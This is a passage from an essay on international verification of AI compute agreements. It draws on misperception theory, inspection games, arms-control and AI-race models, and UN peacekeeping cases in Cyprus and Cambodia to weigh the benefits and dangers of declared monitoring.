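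People also tend to count evidence as proof of their own theory when it fits a rival theory just as well. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading that way. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, although at first it fitted an invasion equally well. The request for a site's power-supply drawings, mentioned earlier, likewise fits a routine check as well as it fits sabotage.

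Jervis suspects that governments overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason is that some officials consider suspicion part of their job. Training may also contribute. In an experiment with ambiguous pictures, advanced police students saw more violence than beginners. But a bias towards suspicion can be sensible if trusting an enemy would do far more harm than quarrelling with a friend, and Jervis warns against simply correcting for it.

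The monitor can unintentionally add to the problem. Officials who have spent months designing an inspection scheme tend to think its purpose is obvious, and those with nothing to hide tend to assume that others can see that. The watched state took no part in their discussions and has different worries. It may also mistake a technician's error for policy, since governments usually overestimate how well other governments are coordinated.

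Secrecy can confuse the watching government as well. Jervis mentions that American officials who knew of their country's secret reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet behaviour than colleagues who did not. Others who knew may have wrongly assumed that a Soviet message was a reaction to the flights. If one agency hid devices in a rival's data centres without its country's diplomats knowing, the diplomats might mistake the rival's anger for unprovoked hostility.

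He argues that people can more easily absorb contrary information without changing their minds when it arrives piece by piece, because they can explain away each piece. Years of uneventful monthly reports may therefore change a suspicious government's mind less than one large and surprising concession would. If the government discovered a whole network of covert devices, the information would arrive all at once, which suggests that the discovery would do lasting damage.

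This evidence is only suggestive, because Jervis offered hypotheses illustrated with cases he selected, and he criticised other scholars for applying findings about individuals too readily to states. Still, a watched state could use one of his remedies, which is for officials to write down, before events occur, what evidence would count for and against their theory. If a government decided before the first inspection how a hostile monitor would behave differently from a benign one, it would find it harder to treat everything the inspectors did as proof of hostility.

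### Announcing how often inspectors will come, but not when

A monitor also has to stop the watched state from cheating. Inspection games, which mathematicians developed for arms control in the 1960s, provide a stronger argument for announcing something. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another party is keeping to agreed rules that it may have a reason to break. Quality control is different, because a faulty machine does not try to avoid the inspector.

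Suppose the watched state decides each month whether to carry out a forbidden training run at a declared site. Complying is worth 0, cheating successfully is worth 1, and getting caught costs 4. If inspectors come with probability *p* and always detect a violation, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*.

The expected payoff from cheating is negative whenever *p* is above 0.2, so an announced probability slightly above that level deters cheating. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so a heavier penalty lets the inspector deter cheating with fewer visits. Announcing the dates would remove the deterrent, because the state could comply on those days and cheat on the others. If the inspector announced nothing, the state would have to guess the probability and might guess too low.

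The announcement helps the inspector in another way, which the mathematician Michael Maschler described in 1966 and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extended to repeated violations. Suppose that the inspector loses 1 when it inspects an honest state, 5 when it catches a violation and 14 when it misses one. Without a commitment, if the state never cheated, the inspector would lose less by not inspecting, and the state would then gain by cheating. In the only stable outcome, the inspector inspects with probability 0.2 and the state cheats with probability 0.1. The inspector then loses 1.4 on average.

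If the inspector instead commits publicly to a probability just above 0.2, the state does best by complying, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 0.2. The state's average payoff is zero in both cases. Because the announcement helps the inspector without hurting the state, it should be fairly easy to negotiate. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) consider this kind of leadership a natural fit for inspections.

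The commitment has to be believable, because an inspector facing an honest state is always tempted to skip the visit. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel" or another random device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that can be verified. The states could watch the draw together. Checking the probability by counting visits would be much slower. If it were 0.2 a month, a year would still pass without a visit about 7% of the time.

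A fixed quota of visits would undermine the scheme because the watched state would know when none remained. In von Stengel's model, it complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out. With one visit in twelve months and the same gain and penalty, his formulas give each of the first eleven months a 1 in 16 chance of the visit and the last month a 5 in 16 chance. If the visit comes before the last month, as it does in 11 years out of 16, the state carries out its forbidden run in a later month. Deciding at random each month whether to inspect, with no limit on the total, avoids this but requires about 2.4 visits a year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set a frequency of this kind instead of a fixed number of visits.

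*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also includes a version of the game in which an inspection catches a violator only some of the time. If it does so half the time, the announced probability has to be twice as high, above 0.4. At a given penalty, a low enough chance of detection makes deterrence impossible. In the earlier example, inspectors who checked only 20 serial numbers had an 18% chance of noticing that 600 of 60,000 chips were missing. With a penalty of 4, even an inspection every month would not deter a state from removing those chips. The inspectors would have to check more chips, or the treaty would need a heavier penalty.

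False alarms are the opposite problem. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) points out that both sides want to avoid them, and they matter more where trust is low. If 5% of visits to an honest state led to a mistaken accusation, and each month carried a 0.2 probability of a visit, the state would be wrongly accused at least once in about 11% of years. A government that already suspected the inspectors might well see the accusation as a pretext.

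Inspection games model whether the watched state will cheat and treat the inspector's motives as known. A hostile monitor could announce an inspection probability of 0.2 and keep to it, so the announcement, like a scheduled visit, does not change the watched state's suspicion of the monitor's motives. A public draw does explain why the inspectors have come this month, which might otherwise cause alarm. The draw set the date, so a hostile monitor could not have chosen it.

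That answer holds only if every visit is chosen by the random draw. A monitoring body that receives a tip from a foreign intelligence agency will not want to wait several months for the next draw, and it may be tempted to pass off an urgent visit as a random one. If the watched state noticed, it would have reason to doubt all the earlier draws too. A separate, openly declared procedure for urgent visits would be safer. The watched state would not welcome learning that someone had accused it, but it would know the real reason for the visit.

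## Formal models in which more transparency raises the danger

Political scientists and economists have modeled two ways that transparency can raise the danger even when no one misreads anything. Inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a later conflict, leaving the watched state worse off for letting them in. Rivals that can see each other's progress may also discover that they are close enough to race.

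### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually do better by agreeing on limits and sharing the savings, and they could let inspectors in if they worried about cheating.

In their model, the watching state either offers to settle its disputes with the watched state or takes costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. The watched state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to arm in secret. Monitors sometimes miss secret arming but never raise a false alarm. Opening up makes detection more likely, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors can note targets and recruit informants. Apart from the secret arming, both states know everything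 relevant, including what each would gain from a conflict.

For an agreement to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits the two states share are worth 10 over time. A conflict would leave the watching state with 6 and the watched state with 2, destroying the rest. A secret weapons programme costs the watched state 0.1 a year and has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, which would raise the value of its position to 7.5. Both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. If *t* is the chance that monitors detect an unfinished programme in a given year, the watched state has no reason to cheat when

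0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (7.5 − 2) − 0.1.

The left side is the reward for compliance that a state that cheats can expect to lose, either because monitors catch it or because its success becomes obvious. The right side is what the state can expect to gain from cheating. The condition holds if *t* is at least 0.37.

Now suppose that satellites and spies alone achieve a detection rate of 0.2, so inspectors have to supply the rest. If each extra ten percentage points of detection moves 0.1 from the watched state to the watching state in any later conflict, an agreement is possible at any detection rate above 0.39. If each ten points moves 0.5, the required rate rises to 0.65, because a watching state that would do better in a conflict wants a larger share of the benefits, which leaves less to reward compliance. But in this second case, no division of the benefits at a rate above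 0.40 would both keep the watching state from attacking and keep the watched state from shutting the inspectors out, so no level of openness works.

The danger arises even if the watching state has no hostile plans, because it cannot commit to never using what it learns. Announcing the inspectors' aims more clearly would therefore not change any number in the example.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with cases from three periods. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because building a battleship took years and spies could easily see it. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which a country could expand quickly from its civilian population and industry. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, even though it understood them well. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far British stocks of war material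 had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed after it proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

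The arms races in the three periods, which include Iraq's after 1990, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy instead. Their account of the INF talks shows how hard it is to judge whether secrecy is the real reason. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their military's objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

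An international monitoring body could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would work only if both sides trusted the body to report violations and to keep out the other side's spies, which the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do.

### Proving what a monitor did not collect

The choice of monitoring tool also affects how much the watched state gives away. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that states need what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that they can limit what a tool collects and the watched state can confirm that the limit holds. This is hard to achieve with human inspectors. The host can decide where they go and how long they stay, but it cannot stop them from looking around, and confiscating their notes does not reveal what they remember. American and Soviet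 inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, and both governments quietly accepted it. A mounted camera, by contrast, has a fixed view and resolution.

Proof also carries a risk for the watching state, because explaining how an advanced sensor works may give away that state's technology. Vaynman therefore sees an advantage in old and well-known equipment. This reasoning supports the simple, openly published sensor designs that Baker and colleagues want for data centres.

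Using AI to analyse monitoring data makes control harder to demonstrate, because governments keep their algorithms secret and even a system's owner often cannot explain how it reaches its results. It also makes it harder for a watched state to know which details to hide. Vaynman expects fears of spying to persist even where the monitor collects nothing extra. A state that concluded such a monitor was spying would be wrong, and it would have no good way to find out.

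How much an inspection exposes also depends on the technology. Daley takes two scales from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets if the technology is also deeply integrated.

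Missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify and separate from most other activity. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant may hold many trade secrets. Nuclear fuel plants are in between. They can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, but they have little to do with the rest of the economy, which makes close inspection easier to accept.

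AI compute has no single place on these scales, because its position depends on what the monitor has to check.

| What the monitor checks | Telling permitted from forbidden | Unrelated secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in fixed silos | Easy | Few |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Hard | Few |
| Biotechnology plants | Hard | Many |
| The number of chips at a large declared AI site | Fairly easy | Some |
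| What those chips are computing | Hard | Many |

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, a millionfold increase. This growth has made the largest training sites hard to overlook. But as Daley points out, one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Checking a limit on the number of chips would therefore reveal less about these uses than checking a limit on what the chips compute.

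Some newer models also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, without a new training run, so a count of training compute would miss part of what the agreement was meant to control.

### Daley's feedback loop

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were based on political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept rather than on seismic data. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

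Daley fears that AI monitoring could stall over a similar argument and then make it worse. A watched state that fears espionage would restrict access, leaving doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which would require more intrusive inspection and make the watched state more afraid of espionage.

The doubts may be partly genuine. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, writes that opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but whether it would escape detection depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties. A compute threshold would raise similar questions,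 such as how small an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect and how they should count a run split among several companies.

Better AI analysis would strengthen the loop in two ways, because the same tools that find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocent data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, this depends on whether detection or the disclosure of secrets grows faster. In the worked example, the range of possible agreements depends on how much the watched state gives away for each extra point of detection, so a tool that doubled both the detection gained from a visit and the information given away would leave that range unchanged. Daley does not measure either effect. The INF negotiators broke their own deadlock by settling for less access, so negotiators can sometimes avoid the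 loop.

His main remedy is filterability, which means keeping the answer about compliance separate from all other information. A technical body would first specify what kind of adversary the system must withstand, then measure what each device leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. It would also limit how long anyone could keep the data.

Daley also wants the doubts themselves to be tested, with agreed cheating scenarios, disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. A panel that both sides trusted could publish its conclusions but keep sensitive methods secret, so as not to help cheats. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new loophole each time an agreement came close. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the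 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and recommends short cycles of joint tests that could begin before formal negotiations.

He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it, because some leakage is unavoidable and checking the filter is itself a form of monitoring. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. If he is right, watched states would have less reason to restrict access. But even with perfect cryptography, governments would still have to judge how much remaining risk to accept, so opponents could still raise the standard of proof.

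### When rivals learn how close they are

Monitoring can also tell rivals who is ahead. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in which this knowledge could make a disaster more likely. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model to races in which the stronger competitor does not always win.

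Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety level. The state with the higher performance wins and deploys the technology, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both states is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser receives 1 minus its enmity, a number that measures how bad it is to lose, so at an enmity of 0.9 a safe defeat is worth 0.1.

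Decisiveness, written *m*, measures how much a small lead matters. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.5 gives it a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or the other's. In the private condition, each state knows only its own capability, and in the public condition, each knows both.

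The formulas are simplest when the better performer always wins. With private information, each state's safety level is its capability divided by (1 + enmity), capped at 1. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, also capped at 1. The table applies these formulas to an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3.

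| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.4 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.6 and 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 13% | 27% |

Two strong states that cannot see each other's capability both expect to be ahead, so they take full precautions. Once they learn that they are almost level, each cuts back on precautions to get ahead. Openness has the opposite effect when the states are unequal, because the leader learns that it can take full precautions and still win. On average, openness doubles the risk in this example, although it gives both states only true information. States that did not even know their own capability would take full precautions.

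The result depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they ranged only from 0 to 1, the average risk would be about 65% with private information and 63% with public information. Secrecy helps less in that range because a weak state takes large risks even when it doesn't know its rival's capability.

The effect of transparency also depends on how decisive a performance lead is. When luck plays a larger part, cutting safety gives a state less advantage, and states that know they are close restore their precautions quickly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical example, public information is safer when the decisiveness parameter *m* is below about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.

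They suspect that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British officials believed a bomb was within reach. If AI develops the same way, revealing capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end. Nobody has measured how decisive an AI race is, so negotiators cannot use the model to determine which of these conditions they face.

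Compute monitoring could move states from the private condition towards the public one, because chip registries and declared training runs reveal some of each state's capability. The effect would be smaller if rivals already had good estimates of that capability from satellites and trade records.

The historical support for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of rivals learning that they are close. The United States had not treated its satellite programme as urgent, but it launched its own satellite less than four months later. The example shows haste, but not the neglect of precautions that the model describes.

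### Where false beliefs do the damage

Another of their examples concerns a mistake that more openness might have corrected. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

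Reliable monitoring would have exposed the exaggeration sooner, but it might not have calmed the race. The United States was still building missiles well after it knew it was ahead, and it had built more than 1,000 by 1965. This fits poorly with the idea that rivals compete less once they learn that one is far ahead.

The mistake over Soviet missiles concerned a rival's strength, and senior American officials believed that Iraq refused inspections because it had weapons to hide. In both cases the government that wanted information misjudged the other side, so these are also not examples of a watched state misreading monitoring. Of the arguments in this section, only Vaynman's point about AI-based analysis describes a watched state that sees espionage where there is none.

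The British ministers of the 1930s had accurate beliefs, as do the evenly matched states in the race model, so explaining the monitoring better would not help them. The racing states would be safer if the monitor did not tell them how close the race was.

### When rivals can respond

States in the race model choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes openness more useful. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

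If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the stable outcome is pacing, in which a company that is far enough ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, so the companies could get stuck in a race even though pacing was also possible.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each company's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed period, and find that pacing becomes harder to sustain. Suppose safety research moves at 40% of full speed and both companies agree to match that pace. If progress stays hidden for six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead of 3.6 months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A one-month delay cuts that lead to 0.6 months, so monitoring that shortens the delay makes cheating less attractive. The model's companies maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think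 the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In a separate model, they examine how the speed of monitoring affects a race in which stopping is irreversible.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives some support to both views of openness. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. A racing state accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. When the states are nearly level and do not think a catastrophe would be too damaging, both race for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. Moderate uncertainty about whether either could succeed makes pausing rational in more cases. Under other conditions, both would prefer a joint pause but fear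 that the other will break it, so evidence that the rival had stopped would be valuable.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a state can learn about a rival's behaviour without learning much about its capability. Roussel and colleagues describe states that need to know whether a rival has paused, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what states know about each other's capability. A monitoring body could therefore report whether anyone had carried out a forbidden training run while keeping the size and timing of permitted runs confidential.

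Even that would reveal something about relative strength. If an agreement set the same compute limit for both states and each knew the other was training right up to it, both could infer that they were probably close in strength.

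## Comparative studies and experiments on watching and being watched

Models can show how monitoring might help or harm, but not how often either happens. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared how often pairs of states with and without reconnaissance satellites had military disputes that caused heavy casualties between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

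In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke attribute this mainly to the loss of surprise. An attacker that knows it is being watched cannot count on catching its target unprepared. The target can worry less about a sudden attack, so it has less reason to strike first. The result held when they allowed for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

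Early and Gartzke's argument also bears on the difference between open and secret collection. If a spy finds a gap in an enemy's air defences and the spy's government mentions it in negotiations, the enemy will close it, so the secret is most useful in an attack. A satellite's target already knows about the satellite and can do little to stop it, so a government can confront a rival with satellite evidence and keep watching afterwards. Early and Gartzke expect advantages that can be revealed without being lost to lead to concessions more often than to war.

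Early and Gartzke's argument fits very large data centres well, because a government could complain about a new site and still observe it, whereas repeated complaints based on an informant inside the laboratory would expose the informant. If they are right, covert sources on AI training would tempt governments to exploit what they learned, while open sources would give them something to negotiate over. But their statistics compare states that have satellites with states that don't, and do not test whether openness explains the difference.

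A fall in serious disputes is also weak evidence about misreading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites prevent six surprise attacks but cause one new dispute, because a government mistakes routine photography for the selection of targets. Serious disputes fall by five even though misreading has increased. A government might even stay peaceful because it wrongly believed that its rival had chosen targets and was about to strike.

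There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. The states that could build satellites were unusual in many ways, and statistical controls remove only the differences researchers can measure. The satellites were also only partly declared, since governments admit to watching from space but keep their cameras' precise abilities secret.

### Peacekeepers as monitors

UN peacekeeping offers a closer parallel to an international monitoring body. In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) studied missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia, along with the Concert of Europe, the forum in which the great powers managed crises after 1814. He used documents and interviews to follow individual incidents and judge whether information from these institutions changed what people believed or did. The peacekeepers monitored openly, under mandates that the parties had accepted.

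He distinguishes between correcting people's false fears about their opponents and correcting their false beliefs about the mission itself. Only the second concerns people misreading the monitoring. He also asks whether information helped the mission deter or stop violations.

| Mission | Reduced false fears about opponents | Corrected false beliefs about the mission | Deterred or stopped violations |
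|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Golan Heights | Weak to moderate | No evidence | Weak |
| Namibia | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Cambodia | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak, with failures |

The UN organised an election in Cambodia in 1993, after more than twenty years of civil war. Some voters had heard that the pencils in the polling stations contained radio beacons that would transmit their votes to satellites. Others feared secret electronic eyes. Both groups suspected covert surveillance inside an open operation, much as a government might suspect that an inspector's power meter also copied network traffic.

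The UN answered with a radio station, puppet shows, singers and town meetings that explained how the vote would stay secret. Its staff usually avoided rebutting hostile propaganda point by point, because that tended to give it credibility. Instead, they repeated their own message and shifted its emphasis to address the most harmful rumour. The station also reported attacks by the Khmer Rouge, the guerrilla movement that opposed the election, even though the news frightened people. Lindley thinks this honesty helped when voting began and the station's reporters around the country could say that it was safe. Turnout reached 90%. It was 96% in Namibia, where the UN ran a similar campaign before the election that led to independence from South Africa.

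Lindley believes the Cambodian election might have failed without the information campaign. He acknowledges that the presence of 16,000 peacekeepers also calmed people, and his method cannot separate the two effects.

The same mission had much less success with the armed factions. When it verified that Vietnamese forces had left Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to believe it. The State of Cambodia, which governed most of the country, obstructed UN monitoring of its administration. The voters had few other sources of information and could check some of what they heard by going to vote. The factions, however, were having their own conduct checked by the UN, and they had plans that an honest monitor might upset. A government with a secret training programme would be more like the factions than the voters.

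### A playground in Nicosia

The case of Cyprus shows that a monitor can do nearly everything right and still convince few people. Peacekeepers there patrol a buffer zone between Greek Cypriot and Turkish forces. In June 1995 the Turkish Cypriot authorities began building what they called a playground on the Roccas Bastion, part of the old walls of Nicosia. It had concrete tunnels underneath and overlooked a main telecommunications centre on the Greek Cypriot side.

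The UN had told the Greek Cypriot National Guard about the playground twice in advance. When digging began, the Guard's chief of staff still called it a ruse, and Greek Cypriot newspapers ran 10 to 15 suspicious stories a day. The UN asked for an inspection. The Turkish side blocked the UN's view of the site and burned down an observation post above it, so peacekeepers flew over in helicopters. Inspectors got in about three weeks after the first request, once the Security Council and the Secretary-General had taken up the matter.

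The Secretary-General then published their findings with a detailed diagram. The building work did not meet normal military specifications or follow any evident military logic, but it seemed "unnecessarily elaborate and costly" for a playground. The head of the National Guard rejected the finding that the work did not look military. A year later, a Greek Cypriot official told Lindley that the inspections had eased the worst of the crisis, though his side still suspected a future military use. A Turkish Cypriot official said the same reports proved the whole affair had been a lie.

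The fear that remained may have been justified. Lindley went to the park twice and asked to use the underground toilets, but was refused both times. He noticed that the doors were thick metal with small peephole windows, and he doubts that it was an ordinary park. An outside observer could not count every remaining suspicion as a misreading without knowing more about the site than the inspectors did.

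The UN's position was often weakest in disputes about what had been there before. Officers had drawn the ceasefire lines with a thick pencil on a 1:400,000 map, so the mark covered about 300 metres on the ground, which was wider than the buffer zone at many points. The mission also had no complete set of photographs of the zone. In May 1996 Greek Cypriot soldiers replaced some barrels in one of their positions with the same number of similar ones, as the rules allowed. Turkish officers insisted that the position had changed, even after UN officers walked them to it and showed them earlier sketches. A monitor of AI chips would face the same kind of argument without an agreed inventory from the start.

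In another dispute that year, a UN officer helped both sides back down after a reassuring report had failed. Turkish soldiers repaired a bunker, the Greek Cypriots thought they were strengthening it, and each side began to build in response. The UN explained that the original work was only a repair, but this calmed neither side. A few days later, a UN officer stood in the buffer zone, talking to the Turkish soldiers in front of him and to the Greek Cypriots by phone, while both sides took down their new work one step at a time. Neither side had to change its opinion of the other, because each could stop as soon as the officer reported that the other had stopped. A monitoring body could use the same approach if two states agreed to shut down clusters of chips in matching stages.

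The UN peacekeepers sometimes kept the peace by withholding information. Turkish soldiers once put up a forbidden wall overnight and promised to remove it, but the UN discovered that they had only covered it with sandbags. The Greek Cypriots saw the sandbags and were satisfied, so the UN did not correct them. Their suspicion fell because they wrongly believed the wall was gone. If they had later learned what the UN knew, they would have had good reason to doubt its other reports.

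Lindley's best evidence from Cyprus on beliefs about the monitor itself comes from June 1996, when a Turkish soldier shot a Greek Cypriot soldier, Stelios Panayi, in the buffer zone. Television reported the shooting within five hours, while UN officers were still sorting through conflicting reports, and false stories of several gunmen and several wounded spread. Greek Cypriots were also angry that the peacekeepers had been slow to reach Panayi. Their anger faded once the UN explained that Turkish soldiers had fired repeated warning shots to keep the peacekeepers back. Greek Cypriots had misread the monitor's conduct, and a factual explanation largely corrected the mistake, but only after the most dangerous hours, when both sides rushed soldiers and heavy weapons to the area.

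One practice of the Cyprus mission resembles declared monitoring in a stricter sense. Before demonstrations, the UN's chief of staff told the Turkish side what the peacekeepers would do and asked about its concerns. He believed this built trust. Lindley reports no comparison with demonstrations where the UN gave no such notice.

### Where a monitor's information counts

UN inspectors have checked limits on Israeli and Syrian forces on the Golan Heights since 1974. Both armies watch each other with their own equipment, so the inspectors can tell them little. One UN officer suggested that the inspections could be seen as tests of the UN itself, because each side already knew roughly what the other had. In Lindley's account, the area was quiet mainly because neither side wanted a war there.

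He concludes that a monitor's information can calm people only under fairly narrow conditions. They must already have some false fears, but must not be so hostile that they reject whatever the monitor reports. It also helps if their other sources of information are few or poor, as in Namibia and Cambodia, where many people could not read and the existing media were biased.

The United States and China would probably fall outside the easiest part of that band. Both have powerful intelligence agencies and plenty of media, but each would still be uncertain about how the other was using its chips. Lindley expects a monitor to struggle when uncertainty is high and rival sources of information are strong. A monitor might do better with smaller states that cannot easily check what the large ones say about each other.

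His ratings need some care because one researcher chose the cases and made all the judgements. More importantly, none of the missions had a covert counterpart, so although the cases show that people can misread declared monitoring and that explanation sometimes helps, they don't show whether people would have misread hidden monitoring more often.

Lindley notes that other scholars, including Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, argue that transparency can aggravate tensions, make bargaining harder and even lead to conflict. Some of his own evidence supports them. In Nicosia, many press stories competed with the UN's findings, and each side picked out the parts of the official report that fitted what it already believed. Lindley also mentions theoretical work in which unclear information hurts cooperation between parties that want to cooperate but helps it between hostile ones.

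Two episodes suggest that openness may alarm states or endanger negotiations rather than reassure. In January 1815, during a crisis over Poland and Saxony, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary revealed it to the Tsar the next day. The Tsar was probably more alarmed than before, but Russia then made Prussia back down and the crisis ended. In the negotiations that produced the Golan mission, the American mediator Henry Kissinger did not tell Israel or Syria everything the other wanted. Lindley thinks the talks might have collapsed if the two had known how far apart they were. States negotiating over AI might likewise want a declared inspection system but private talks about its terms.

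### Images that governments do not control

Commercial satellite companies would do some of the same work as a monitoring body, and their customers can publish images that governments want to keep secret. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) examines how publishing such images affects public opinion. In one of its examples, President Trump announced in 2018, after meeting Kim Jong-un, that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports included commercial satellite images that identified thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases.

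Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos ran survey experiments, in which researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers. They found that commercial images could shift opinion. Depending on their content, the images also strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from government sources.

If a monitoring body reported that a large data centre was idle, independent pictures could damage the body's credibility by showing the cooling equipment at work, or support it by showing a quiet site. An honest monitor therefore has a reason to welcome outside observers. But outside observers also limit what the monitor can keep confidential, since a government that agreed to a discreet inspection might still find pictures of the site in a newspaper.

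However, these experiments differ considerably from the problem a watched state faces. They measured how members of the public respond to information about foreign policy, whereas a government under inspection has its own experts and wants to know what the inspectors intend. A satellite image can show that government that the inspectors described a building correctly, but not why they wanted the wiring plan.

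### An AI race in plain view

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a simple race game. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, they chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied companies split the prize.

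Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would lose all its earnings. That risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% risk.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before the experiment failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The payoffs may explain the first result. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a company could win by choosing Unsafe in just one of nine rounds. Even at the 90% maximum, doing so carried only a 10% risk and gave an average payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 if both companies always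 chose Safe.

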